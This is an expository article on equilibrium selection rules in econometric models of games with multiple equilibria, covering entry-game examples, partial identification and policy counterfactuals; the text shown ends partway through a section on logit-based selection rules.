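# Equilibrium selection rules in games with several equilibria: what they are, whether data reveal them, and whether they survive a policy change

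## What an equilibrium selection rule is

An equilibrium selection rule is a function that takes the public information in a game and returns a probability for each of the game's equilibria. Many games have several equilibria, and a model of the players' preferences does not by itself determine which will occur, or how often. Some authors call this function a "selection mechanism".

The gap matters most to economists who fit games to data on actual choices. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) describes early examples in which the players are small firms deciding whether to enter a local market, or a husband and wife deciding whether to take paid work. Later studies apply the same kind of model to airlines choosing routes.

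A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A player using a pure strategy takes one action for certain, and a player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

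### A game with three equilibria

Two firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market. Firm i earns aᵢ if it enters alone and aᵢ − d if both enter, so d is the profit a firm loses when the other also enters. A firm that stays out earns zero. Both firms know all of these numbers, which makes this a game of complete information.

Take a₁ = a₂ = 0.4 and d = 1. A firm alone in the market earns 0.4, and two firms together lose 0.6 each. Each firm does best to enter if the other stays out, and to stay out if the other enters. So "firm 1 alone" and "firm 2 alone" are both equilibria. An empty market is not an equilibrium, because either firm could earn 0.4 by entering. A market with both firms is not one either, because either firm could avoid a loss of 0.6 by staying out.

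The third equilibrium is mixed. If firm 2 enters with probability q, firm 1 expects 0.4 − q from entering and zero from staying out. Firm 1 is willing to randomise only when the two are equal, which happens at q = 0.4. The same reasoning applies to firm 2, so each firm enters with probability 0.4. Because the firms randomise independently, both enter with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, neither enters with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and each firm is the only entrant with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

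| Equilibrium | Neither enters | Firm 1 alone | Firm 2 alone | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁: firm 1 enters, firm 2 stays out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g₂: firm 2 enters, firm 1 stays out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g₃: each enters with probability 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

For other payoffs, firm 1's probability of entry in the mixed equilibrium is a₂/d and firm 2's is a₁/d. Each firm's probability depends on its rival's profits, not its own, because it has to keep the rival indifferent between entering and staying out. Mixed equilibria in general have this odd feature, which may be one reason much of the applied literature considers only pure equilibria.

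The payoff state, written w, is everything that determines the players' payoffs in one play of the game. Because d is the same in every market, w is the pair (a₁, a₂) in this game. Whatever its rival does, a firm stays out if aᵢ is below 0 and enters if aᵢ is above d. In either case the rival has a single best reply, so the game has a single equilibrium. Multiple equilibria arise when a₁ and a₂ both lie between 0 and d, and this square of payoff states is the game's multiplicity region.

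### The rule and the reduced form

A selection rule is a function e, where e(g | w) is the probability that the firms play equilibrium g when the payoff state is w. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) lists the conditions it must satisfy in the entry game with pure strategies: the probabilities are never negative, they add up to one, and any outcome that is not an equilibrium has probability zero. If the game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium therefore has probability one.

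Each observation arises in steps, much as Canen and Song (2026) describe for their entry game in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*. A market draws a payoff state w from a distribution common to all markets. An equilibrium g is selected from those at w with probability e(g | w), and the firms play it, randomising if it is mixed. The researcher sees which firms entered and any recorded part of the payoff state, but not which equilibrium they played.

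Let g(y | w) be the probability that equilibrium g gives to outcome y. Averaging over the equilibria gives the reduced form, the probability of each outcome given the payoff state:

P(y | w) = Σ e(g | w) · g(y | w), with the sum running over all equilibria g at w.

In *Discerning Solution Concepts*, Kashaev and Salcedo (2019) work through the case in which the firms play each of the three equilibria with probability 1/3. At a₁ = a₂ = 0.4 and d = 1, each firm is then alone in the market with probability (1 + 0 + 0.24)/3, or about 0.41. The probability that neither enters is 0.12, and the probability that both enter is about 0.05. If the rule instead tosses a fair coin between the two pure equilibria, each firm is alone with probability 0.5, and the other two outcomes never occur. The firms and their payoffs are the same in both calculations, so the difference in probabilities comes entirely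 from the selection rule.

Without a selection rule, the model has many reduced forms and does not determine which one applies. Econometricians call such a model incomplete. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* credits Elie Tamer with distinguishing this from the worse case of an incoherent model, which has no reduced form because it predicts no outcome at some payoff states. Earlier econometricians had tried to exclude both by requiring a unique outcome at every payoff state. In the entry game, that requirement holds only if at least one firm's entry has no effect on the other's profit, which rules out the mutual competition the model was meant to measure.

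### One draw for the whole game, or a probability at each state

In the definition above, the payoff state comes first and the equilibrium second. Canen and Song use that order in their introductory example, but in their general model an equilibrium of the whole game comes first, then the payoff state, then the actions. The second order makes sense only if an equilibrium is a complete plan that lists what the players would do at every payoff state that could arise.

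Suppose there are two payoff states, (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), and the firms play only pure equilibria. Either firm could be the entrant at each state, so there are four plans. One rule puts probability 1/2 on "firm 1 at both states" and 1/2 on "firm 2 at both states". Under another, a separate fair coin toss determines the entrant at each state, which puts probability 1/4 on each plan. Under both rules, firm 1 is the entrant half the time at each state, so the rules have the same reduced form. If each market has its own draw and is observed once, no amount of data could distinguish them.

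The difference between the two ways of writing the rule matters when the game changes. Suppose a policy changes the equilibria at (0.5, 0.5) but not those at (0.4, 0.4). The list of plans changes, so a distribution over the old list no longer applies. The probabilities at (0.4, 0.4) are still defined and can be compared before and after the policy. Canen and Song therefore state their invariance condition one payoff state at a time, requiring selection to stay the same wherever the equilibrium actions do.

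One draw may also apply to every market in a data set. The data then contain only one equilibrium at each state, even if the game has several. Many estimators for games with private information rely on an assumption of this kind. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019) call it very strong in *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*.

### Why the rule may depend only on public information

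Public information is what all the players observe and know the others observe. In the entry game above, it includes the whole payoff state. In games where it does not, a selection rule may use only the public part. This is because each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the others' strategies in that same equilibrium, so players must know which equilibrium is being played.

In the entry game, for example, suppose a coin that only firm 1 can see decides between the pure equilibria, with heads for firm 1 alone and tails for firm 2 alone. Firm 2 would have to enter on tails and stay out on heads, but it can't see the coin. Firm 1 enters half the time, so firm 2 expects 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 from entering and stays out. Firm 1 can then earn 0.4 by entering on tails too, so it enters alone whatever the coin shows.

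The result of the coin toss must be common knowledge between the firms. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) defines a fact as common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Even if both firms see the coin, firm 1 cannot count on firm 2 to act on it if firm 1 suspects that firm 2 missed the toss. A public announcement is the usual way to make a fact common knowledge.

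In a game with private information, this limits how finely the rule can distinguish between payoff states. Aguirregabiria and Mira consider a school class in which each student chooses high or low effort, gains more from effort when classmates also work hard, and has a private cost of effort. At one setting of their model, where the index of the teacher's effort is 0.52, there are three equilibria, in which each student works hard with probability 0.054, 0.521 or 0.937. The selected equilibrium may depend on the teacher, who is the same for all students, but it cannot depend on one student's private cost, because the other students would then not know how likely their classmates were to work hard. Aguirregabiria and Mira therefore assume that the selected equilibrium is statistically independent of all private information.

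Players can coordinate on private signals, but the result is a different kind of equilibrium. For example, an adviser to the two firms might pick one of three outcomes with equal probability (firm 1 enters alone, firm 2 enters alone, neither enters) and tell each firm only its own part. A firm told to enter knows that its rival is staying out, so it enters and earns 0.4. A firm told to stay out believes that its rival is entering with probability 1/2, so it expects −0.1 from entering and stays out. Neither firm gains by ignoring the advice, so the arrangement is an equilibrium, which Robert Aumann called a correlated equilibrium. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) attributes the difference from Nash equilibrium to the players' beliefs, since in a correlated equilibrium a player's beliefs about the others may vary with the strategy that the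 player has chosen.

No selection rule over Nash equilibria could reproduce the adviser's outcomes. The firms never both enter under the adviser, so the rule would have to give probability zero to the mixed equilibrium, in which both sometimes enter. But the mixed equilibrium is the only one of the three that can leave the market empty, and the market is empty a third of the time under the adviser. A researcher who suspects private coordination therefore has to define the selection rule over a wider set of equilibria. Canen and Song do this in their general model, which uses a version of correlated equilibrium for games with private information.

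### What the rule may depend on, and what the researcher sees

The rule can depend on any public information, whether or not it affects payoffs. History can matter, because if firm 1 served the market last year, both firms may expect it to do so again. Labels can matter too. "The husband works" and "the wife works" are different equilibria even for a couple with identical wages, and custom may favour one of them. A regulator's announcement or a remark in the trade press can also affect which equilibrium is played. De Paula quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson as saying that anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them all to expect it, and so to play it.

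The limiting case is a sunspot, a publicly observed event that affects no payoff but that players use to coordinate on an equilibrium. *Sunspot Equilibrium in General Quitting Games* (2018) models it as a number between 0 and 1 that chance draws afresh before each stage of the game and shows to every player. Two firms that agree to let firm 1 enter when the number is below one half, and firm 2 otherwise, have a workable arrangement, unlike the firms with the hidden coin. (A policy announcement could serve as a sunspot too.)

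Public here means known to all the players, and the researcher may know much less. Aguirregabiria and Mira sort the information the researcher lacks into three kinds. The first is known to only one player, such as how hard a student finds it to study. The second is known to all the players and affects payoffs, such as the quality of a classroom. The third is also known to all the players but affects only which equilibrium they expect. For example, two classes with the same teacher quality, the same budget and students with the same recorded characteristics may end up in different equilibria because of some trivial circumstance that every student knows about but that is missing from the data.

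The probabilities in a selection rule therefore depend on what the researcher observes. Firms that coordinate on a random number know which equilibrium they are in, because they see the number and, given that number, the rule puts probability one on a single equilibrium. A researcher who does not see the number can only average over it, which gives e(g₁ | w) = 1/2. If the researcher later found a record of the number, the selection rule for the same firms would consist of zeros and ones.

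A selection rule is point-identified if unlimited data would determine it, and set-identified if they would only narrow it to a set of possible rules. Suppose firms play only pure equilibria, and data from an enormous number of markets show no firms in 10% of them, both firms in 10%, firm 1 alone in 50% and firm 2 alone in 30%. These figures could arise if "firm 1 alone" is the unique equilibrium in 30% of markets, "firm 2 alone" is the unique equilibrium in 10%, and the 40% in the multiplicity region split evenly between the two outcomes. They could also arise if each firm is the unique entrant in 20% of markets and firm 1 enters alone in three quarters of the 40% in the multiplicity region. With no restriction on payoffs, firm 1's share of the multiplicity region could be anything from zero to one. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) makes the same point for a similar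 entry game, where different selection rules, paired with different strengths of competition, give the same distribution of outcomes.

A second limit on the data is their range. The support of a variable is the set of values that it takes with positive probability or density in the data. If every market on record has between 20,000 and 200,000 inhabitants, a market of 300,000 lies outside the support, and any conclusion about entry there has to come from the model.

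### Solution concepts, refinements and rules

A solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium or correlated equilibrium, defines which combinations of strategies count as possible play. A selection rule assigns probabilities to the members of that set, so, as Kashaev and Salcedo stress, it has no meaning until the solution concept is fixed. If only pure equilibria are allowed in the entry game, the rule is a single number at each payoff state, the probability of g₁, and allowing the mixed equilibrium as well adds a second number.

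Even with a selection rule that looks correct, a model can mislead if its solution concept is wrong. Kashaev and Salcedo compare two accounts of an entry game. In one, firms play pure Nash equilibria, and the more profitable firm is always the entrant in the multiplicity region. In the other, firms are so wary of each other that neither enters in that region. The two accounts generate identical data if the effect of competition is suitably larger in the second. But their predictions differ for a subsidy that firm 1 receives for entering markets that firm 2 does not serve. The subsidy always reduces the number of markets without a firm under the Nash account, but can increase it under the other, because it enlarges the region in which wariness keeps both firms out. Aradillas-Lopez (2025), in *Estimation and inference in discrete games with uncertain behavior*, addresses this kind of doubt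 by allowing each observation to come from any of several models of behaviour, each with multiple solutions, so that selection operates among the models as well as within them.

A refinement adds a requirement to the solution concept that rules out some equilibria. The standard refinement in dynamic models of industries, Markov perfect equilibrium, lets strategies depend only on variables that currently affect payoffs. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021), this shrinks the set of equilibria substantially, though such models typically still have more than one. A selection rule must then choose among those that remain. A refinement also serves as a selection rule only if it leaves exactly one equilibrium at every payoff state. Risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when the others' choices are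 uncertain, is a candidate.

An instruction such as "always take the best equilibrium for firm 1" is a selection rule. In the worked example, firm 1 earns 0.4 in g₁, zero in g₂ and an average of zero in g₃, where it is indifferent between entering and staying out. The instruction therefore means e(g₁ | w) = 1 and e(g₂ | w) = e(g₃ | w) = 0. Canen and Song cite a 2008 study by Panle Jia that uses this kind of rule, selecting the most profitable equilibrium for a given firm. "The more profitable firm enters" is also a rule of zeros and ones, but it varies with the payoff state. It selects firm 1 at (0.6, 0.4) and firm 2 at (0.4, 0.6). At (0.4, 0.4) the two firms are equally profitable, so the rule needs a tie-breaker.

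### What a prediction about a policy requires

A counterfactual prediction is a prediction of what players would do under a policy that is not the one in force in the data. Let the policy turn each payoff state w into f(w). Then the predicted probability of outcome y is the average, over the markets' payoff states, of

Σ e*(g | f(w)) · g*(y | f(w)), with the sum running over the equilibria at f(w) after the policy.

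The stars refer to the new situation. The researcher needs both g*, the equilibria of the game under the policy, and e*, the probabilities with which players will choose among them. If the payoffs are known, the researcher can compute g*, but payoffs and Nash equilibrium alone do not determine e*.

A subsidy of 0.2 to firm 1 moves the payoff state from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.4), with d still equal to 1. The pure equilibria stay the same. In the mixed equilibrium, firm 2's probability of entry rises from 0.4 to 0.6, because firm 2 must enter more often to keep firm 1 indifferent, while firm 1's stays at 0.4. So firm 1's probability of entry is still 1, 0 or 0.4, depending on the equilibrium, and the subsidy can affect firm 1's entry only if the selection rule changes. Kashaev and Salcedo think this could happen in practice, because a subsidised firm might become more likely to be the one that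 enters in markets with more than one pure equilibrium.

If the rule is unknown, the prediction for firm 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. One can report that whole range. *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) derives the least and most favourable selection rules, which give the two ends of such a range, for games in which one player's action encourages the same action in others.

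The effects of some policies can be predicted without a selection rule. A subsidy of 0.8 to firm 1 changes the payoff state to (1.2, 0.4). Firm 1 then enters whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2 stays out, so there is only one equilibrium. Other policies create several equilibria where there was one. In markets where each firm would lose 0.1 even as a monopolist, the only equilibrium is that neither enters. A subsidy of 0.5 to each firm changes the payoff state in those markets to (0.4, 0.4), which has three equilibria. Past data from those markets can't show how firms choose among equilibria, so the selection probabilities have to come from other markets or from theory.

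## The case for leaving the selection rule unrestricted

Because economic theory rarely determines the selection rule, some econometricians argue that an estimate of the players' payoffs should hold under every possible rule, not just one that makes estimation easy. Jovanovic (1989), in *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, described how multiple equilibria make it hard to learn about payoffs from data. Earlier work had assumed the multiplicity away, but Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, showed how to estimate a two-player game without doing so. Steven Berry and Tamer extended the approach to games of incomplete information in 2006. In 2009 Federico Ciliberto and Tamer applied it to airlines, allowing the rule to depend in any way on profits that the researcher cannot see. Epstein, Kaido and Seo (2016), in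 *Robust Confidence Regions for Incomplete Models*, quote their aim of examining "what can be learned when researchers remain agnostic about this selection function".

### Bounds that hold under any rule

Return to the entry game, with pure equilibria only. Suppose that, at some trial values of the payoff parameters, "firm 1 alone" is the only equilibrium in 30% of markets. Another 10% of markets lie in the multiplicity region. Call these the contested markets, and let s be the share of them in which the rule selects firm 1. Then

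P(firm 1 alone) = 0.30 + 0.10 × s.

Since s lies between 0 and 1, the probability lies between 0.30 and 0.40. This holds whether the rule favours the larger firm, is a coin toss or reflects a custom unknown to the researcher.

The other two outcomes, "neither enters" and "both enter", are never equilibria in a contested market, so the model gives each a single probability under every selection rule. The researcher keeps the trial values only if they match the observed frequencies of those two outcomes exactly and the observed frequency of "firm 1 alone" is between 0.30 and 0.40. If firm 1 were alone in 45% of markets, the researcher could discard the values, because no selection rule could raise the predicted probability of that outcome above 0.40. The values that pass this test form the identified set. When markets differ in recorded characteristics, such as population, the same payoff parameters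 have to pass at every value of those characteristics, which can rule out more parameter values.

### Two explanations of the same data

The set usually contains more than one value, because different payoffs can fit the same data when paired with different selection rules. For example, suppose competition lowers the two firms' profits by different amounts, d₁ and d₂. Each firm's monopoly profit varies across markets, independently of the other's, and is uniformly distributed over an interval of length one. Here are two pairs, each with payoff parameters and a selection rule.

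| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Range of firm 1's monopoly profit, a₁ | −0.2 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| Range of firm 2's monopoly profit, a₂ | −0.3 to 0.7 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Cost of competition to firm 1, d₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cost of competition to firm 2, d₂ | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Selection rule in contested markets | fair coin | always firm 1 |
| "Firm 1 alone" is the only equilibrium | 0.30 | 0.23 |
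| "Firm 2 alone" is the only equilibrium | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Contested markets | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Observed: neither enters** | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| **Observed: both enter** | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Observed: firm 1 alone** | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| **Observed: firm 2 alone** | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In pair A, for example, a market is contested when a₁ lies between 0 and 0.5, which has probability 0.5, and a₂ lies between 0 and 0.2, which has probability 0.2. The share of contested markets is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The coin gives half of these to firm 1, so firm 1 is alone in 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 of all markets. In pair B it is alone in 0.23 + 0.12 = 0.35.

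The pairs produce identical observed frequencies but describe different industries. In pair A, competition hurts firm 1 much more than firm 2, and the firms split contested markets evenly. In pair B, the harm is more equal, and firm 1 wins every contested market.

A researcher who assumes a rule therefore also chooses among payoffs. Assuming a fair coin rules out the payoffs in pair B, because they would then put firm 1 alone in only 29% of markets. Assuming that firm 1 always wins rules out the payoffs in pair A, because they would then put firm 1 alone in 40%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* cites a 1992 study in which Berry tried two rules, one with the incumbent moving first and one with the most profitable firm moving first. The choice of rule can affect the estimates, and data and theory may favour neither rule.

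### Counting entrants instead

Before Tamer's paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, and then Berry, had avoided the problem by modelling the number of entrants rather than which firms entered. Every contested market in the two-firm game has exactly one entrant, so the number of entrants has the same distribution under every rule. In both pairs it is zero with probability 0.06, one with probability 0.79 and two with probability 0.15. A model of the number is complete, and ordinary statistical methods apply to it.

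A researcher who only counts entrants ignores which firm entered. Suppose the two firms in pair B swap their profits and their costs of competition. The distribution of the number of entrants stays the same, so this researcher cannot reject the new payoffs. Data on which firm entered would reject them, because they imply that firm 1 is alone in at least 44% of markets under any selection rule, and the observed figure is 35%. Tamer's inequalities recover some of this information, and Tamer used the multiplicity of equilibria to obtain a more efficient estimator than the existing ones.

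Counting entrants also requires every equilibrium of a market to have the same number of them, which limits how different the firms can be. For example, a town might support either one large shop or two small ones. If the large shop opens, neither small one can make a profit, and if both small ones open, the large one can't. Both outcomes are equilibria, but they have different numbers of entrants. Mixed equilibria cause the same problem even with two identical firms, because the number of entrants is then random.

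For some questions, though, only the number of entrants matters. In *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models*, Kaido and Zhang (2019) look for the best test of whether competition affects entry, judging each test by its power under the selection rule that makes an effect hardest to detect. In the two-firm game, the best test compares monopolies with duopolies and ignores which firm holds the monopoly, because selection alone could produce any imbalance between the firms in markets where either could be the sole entrant.

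### Sharp identified sets

An identified set is sharp if it contains every parameter value that is consistent with the data under some selection rule, and no others. In the two-firm game with pure equilibria, the bounds above give the sharp set. In larger games, bounds on one outcome at a time can include values that are not consistent with the data under any selection rule.

Suppose four firms might enter, but no market has room for more than one. In half of the markets only firms 1 and 2 are viable, and in the other half only firms 3 and 4 are. Each firm's probability of being the entrant can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Data in which the four firms hold 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of markets pass all four tests, but firms 1 and 2 can't together hold 80% of markets if they are viable in only half.

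A condition due to Alfred Galichon and Marc Henry catches such cases by testing groups of outcomes as well as single ones. Koh (2026), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*, states it in terms of the largest probability that any selection rule could give to a group. For trial values of the payoff parameters, the procedure is as follows:

1. List the pure equilibria at every payoff state.
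2. Choose a group of outcomes, such as "firm 1 alone or firm 2 alone".
3. Find the probability of the payoff states at which at least one equilibrium belongs to the group. A rule that favoured the group whenever it could would give it exactly this probability.
4. Reject the trial values if the group's observed probability is higher.
5. Repeat for every group, and at every value of the recorded market characteristics.

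If the trial values pass every test, a theorem guarantees that some selection rule produces the observed data. The researcher therefore does not have to search through the possible rules, which can depend on payoffs in infinitely many ways.

Arie Beresteanu, Ilya Molchanov and Francesca Molinari reached an equivalent result for pure equilibria by treating the list of equilibria as a random set that varies with the payoff state. Their method also covers mixed equilibria. Averaging the outcome probabilities over payoff states, for every possible way of choosing an equilibrium at each state, gives a convex set of distributions. The researcher keeps the trial values if the observed distribution lies in this set. To test this, the researcher checks whether the observed distribution lies beyond the set in any direction.

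The main difficulty is computation. Three potential entrants give 8 possible outcomes and 256 groups of outcomes to test, and four give 65,536 groups. Some groups are redundant, but often too many remain. Koh keeps only the tests on single outcomes, which gives a set that is quick to compute but may be larger than the sharp set. For a model of entry by Walmart and Kmart with nine parameters, this took 112 seconds. An approximate search for the sharp set took 3.9 hours, even after Koh had used the quick method to narrow the search. *Indirect Inference in Incomplete and Partially Identified Econometric Models* (Li and Henry, 2026) instead matches a short statistical summary of the data. In a simulated game with 100 potential entrants, testing one trial value took one to three seconds, but this method loses any information that the summary leaves out.

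In *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference in Models*, Botosaru, Loh and Muris (2026) again include the selection rule in the model as an unknown. With no restriction on the rule, their method recovers the sharp set of Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari for the two-firm game. It can also impose some restrictions, for example that firm 1 wins at least a quarter of contested markets. In pair A, that would raise the lower bound on "firm 1 alone" from 0.30 to 0.325. A researcher can therefore restrict the selection rule without specifying it completely.

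### Selection with no stable frequency

All of these sets rely on the assumption that the frequency of each outcome settles down to a fixed probability as the sample grows. Epstein and colleagues argue that a researcher who claims to know nothing about selection has no basis for assuming this. Selection may depend on something the researcher has not thought of, so the researcher cannot know whether it works the same way in different markets, or whether one market's selection affects another's.

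Suppose firm 1 takes the first contested market to open, firm 2 the next two, firm 1 the next four, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. Firm 1's share of contested markets then never converges, but keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. With the payoffs in pair A, the frequency of "firm 1 alone" keeps swinging between about 33% and 37%. The usual definition of an identified set starts from a fixed observed probability, which doesn't exist in this example.

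Researchers can still learn about payoffs, because in the long run the frequency must stay between 0.30 and 0.40. Epstein and colleagues use this to construct confidence regions that are valid in large samples however selection varies across markets. *Finite Sample Inference in Incomplete Models* (2022) constructs regions that keep their stated coverage in samples of any size.

In simulations by Kaido and Zhang, a test that assumed selection was independent across markets could reject true hypotheses far too often when some or all markets shared an influence on selection. Their own test, which leaves selection unrestricted, kept its error rate under control, though it still assumes that the unobserved parts of payoffs are independent across markets. No test is guaranteed to distinguish two sets of payoffs that could generate the same data under suitable selection rules, as those in pairs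 A and B can.

### A solution concept that includes the rule

A researcher can also avoid specifying a selection rule by adopting a solution concept broad enough to include it. Bayes correlated equilibrium extends the arrangement with the adviser to games with private information. The adviser, now called a mediator, knows the payoff state and all the players' private information. The players know the mediator's plan for advising them and have no reason to disobey the advice. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2023) explains that the concept appeals to econometricians because it covers everything that could happen in Nash equilibrium if the players knew more than the researcher has assumed.

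Suppose that half the markets follow one such plan and half follow another. A mediator could produce the same data with a single plan by secretly tossing a coin in each market to choose between the two. The players would still obey. Under each original plan, a player who receives a given recommendation expects to do at least as well by following it as by ignoring it, so the same is true of an average of the two. The conditions for obedience are linear in the plan's probabilities, so any mixture of plans that satisfy them also satisfies them.

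In a static game, the conditions that define a Bayes correlated equilibrium are linear, so a mixture of these equilibria is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Koh (2022) points out in *Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* that a researcher studying a static game therefore loses nothing by assuming that a single equilibrium generated the data, and needs no separate selection rule. The result does not carry over to dynamic games, where the gain from following today's recommendation depends on what the plan will recommend tomorrow. The conditions are then no longer linear, and a mixture of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. Koh does assume a single equilibrium for dynamic games.

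### From estimates to predictions

A researcher who does not know which rule operated in the data has even less reason to claim to know which one will operate under a new policy. Kline and Tamer (2024) allow for this uncertainty in the predictions they make in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*. Their "counterfactual predictive distribution set" combines four sources of uncertainty, which a subsidy of 0.2 to firm 1 can illustrate.

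A market with the payoffs of pair A has several equilibria when a₁ is 0.3 after the subsidy and a₂ is 0.1. Either firm could be the sole entrant, so the prediction for this market is a set of two outcomes.

The researcher doesn't know a₁ and a₂ in a given market, only how they are distributed, so the prediction becomes a probability distribution over sets of outcomes. With the payoffs in pair A, there is a 0.40 probability after the subsidy that "firm 1 alone" is the only equilibrium, and a 0.10 probability that a market is contested. Firm 1 is therefore alone in 40% to 50% of markets.

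The existing data only partly identify the payoffs. Those in pair B fit the data equally well and give a range of 33% to 45%. Allowing for both possibilities, the range is 33% to 50%. Other payoffs in the identified set could widen it further.

A real data set is finite, so the identified set is estimated with sampling error. Kline and Tamer use Bayesian methods to carry this uncertainty through to the prediction.

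With unlimited data the fourth source disappears, and Kline and Tamer prove that the remaining set is sharp. It can describe profits and welfare as well as entry, and it allows for randomised strategies, which are sometimes unavoidable. Suppose firm 1 finds entry profitable exactly when firm 2 stays out, firm 2 exactly when firm 3 stays out, and firm 3 exactly when firm 1 stays out. If firm 1 enters, firm 3 stays out, so firm 2 enters, but then firm 1 should have stayed out. Assuming that firm 1 stays out leads to a similar contradiction, so the game has no pure equilibrium. In an application to airlines, Kline and Tamer predict quantities such as the probability that no carrier serves a market, and all the computations took less than an hour.

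The data affect these predictions only through the estimated model parameters, which usually describe payoffs. Even if separate records showed that firm 1 had won every contested market before the subsidy, a prediction based only on payoffs would still allow firm 2 to win all of them afterwards. Leaving the selection rule unrestricted protects the prediction against a policy that changes selection, but discards evidence that would be useful if selection stayed the same.

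Li (2026), in *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions*, removes the separate prediction step. Li adds the conditions that describe the policy to those that describe the existing game and treats the predicted quantity as another unknown parameter, so the combined model bounds it directly. Kline and Tamer's method needs a full probability distribution for the unobserved payoffs, whereas Li's can work with weaker assumptions, such as an average of zero. Predicting profits poses a technical problem because a firm's decision to enter shows that it expects at least to break even but sets no upper limit on its profit, and the standard proofs of sharpness do not cover unbounded quantities. Li shows that the bounds are still as tight as any finite sample could justify if the model explicitly states all its restrictions on possible values.

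### When the bounds are too wide

The main objection to leaving the rule unrestricted is that the resulting ranges can be too wide to guide policy. Firm 1 is now a monopolist in 35% of markets, and with the subsidy that share could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, so a regulator can't tell whether the subsidy would increase it.

Published examples can look much worse, but an unrestricted selection rule is not always the cause. In a dynamic entry game that Koh simulated, a rival's presence reduced a firm's profit by 1.4. The method could only place the reduction between −5.1 and 7.4, which leaves open whether competition lowers profit. But this calculation already assumed a single equilibrium, and Koh had instead relaxed an assumption about what the firms know.

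Koh's 2023 study of McDonald's and Burger King left selection unrestricted and varied the assumptions about what the chains know. With no such assumption, the identified set was too large to be informative. Some popular assumptions were so strong that no parameter values fitted the data. The set was informative under an intermediate assumption, that McDonald's knows its own profitability while Burger King may know nothing about its own. Koh also added the assumption that each chain can see its rival's decision and does not want to change its own in response. Under the same assumptions about information, this cut the volume of the identified set to at most 5% of its size under Bayes correlated equilibrium. Researchers can therefore get useful estimates without any assumption about selection if they can defend assumptions about other parts of the game.

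Defenders of wide bounds reply that if the data do not narrow the range, an assumption must. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* quotes a 1950 warning by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl against the temptation to specify a model just so that it identifies what interests the economist. Wide bounds can also settle some questions. Firm 1 is now active in 50% of markets, counting those it shares. After the subsidy it would be active in 58% to 75% under the payoffs in pairs A and B, so its presence would grow under any selection rule.

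The reply is less persuasive when the extreme cases are hard to believe. The 33% figure requires the payoffs in pair B, where firm 1 wins every contested market today, and requires firm 1 to lose all of them once it receives a subsidy. If the researcher assumes only that the subsidy does not reduce firm 1's share of contested markets, the range for "firm 1 alone" under the two pairs shrinks from 33–50% to 45–50%, and the regulator has an answer. Most people would find that assumption reasonable, but data from before the subsidy cannot confirm it.

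## The case for estimating the selection rule from data

Some econometricians estimate the selection rule, as they do the payoffs. Since theory rarely determines the rule, Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, propose using observed play to learn which equilibria people choose. An estimated rule also completes the model, so a researcher can simulate the model and predict a single probability for each outcome instead of a range.

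### When the payoffs are known

Suppose a researcher knows that the payoffs in the entry game are a₁ = a₂ = 0.4 and d = 1, allows for the mixed equilibrium, and observes a very large number of markets with these payoffs. Neither firm enters in 9% of markets, both enter in 4%, only firm 1 enters in 51%, and only firm 2 enters in 36%.

Only the mixed equilibrium can leave a market empty, and it does so with probability 0.36. Since 9% of markets are empty, the firms must play it in 0.09/0.36 = 25% of markets. It leaves firm 1 alone in 0.25 × 0.24 = 6% of all markets. Firm 1 is alone in 51%, so the other 45% must come from g₁. The same subtraction gives 30% for g₂. The selection rule at this payoff state assigns probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 to g₁, g₂ and the mixed equilibrium.

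The data also provide a check on the model, because they contain three independent frequencies and the rule has only two free probabilities. If the firms play the mixed equilibrium in 25% of markets, both should enter in 0.25 × 0.16 = 4% of all markets, as they do. Any other figure would mean that the researcher was wrong about the payoffs or wrong to assume Nash equilibrium.

This method fails in larger games. With more players and actions, the maximum number of equilibria typically exceeds the number of independent frequencies, so even a researcher who knew the payoffs could not recover an unrestricted rule. Bajari and colleagues therefore assume a particular form for the rule.

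### A rule based on features of the equilibria

In their model, the probability of an equilibrium depends on its features, such as whether it is mixed or whether it gives the players the highest total payoff. The formula is a logit, a standard model of choice among alternatives:

e(g | w) = exp(β · x(g, w)) / Σ exp(β · x(h, w)), with the sum running over all equilibria h at w.

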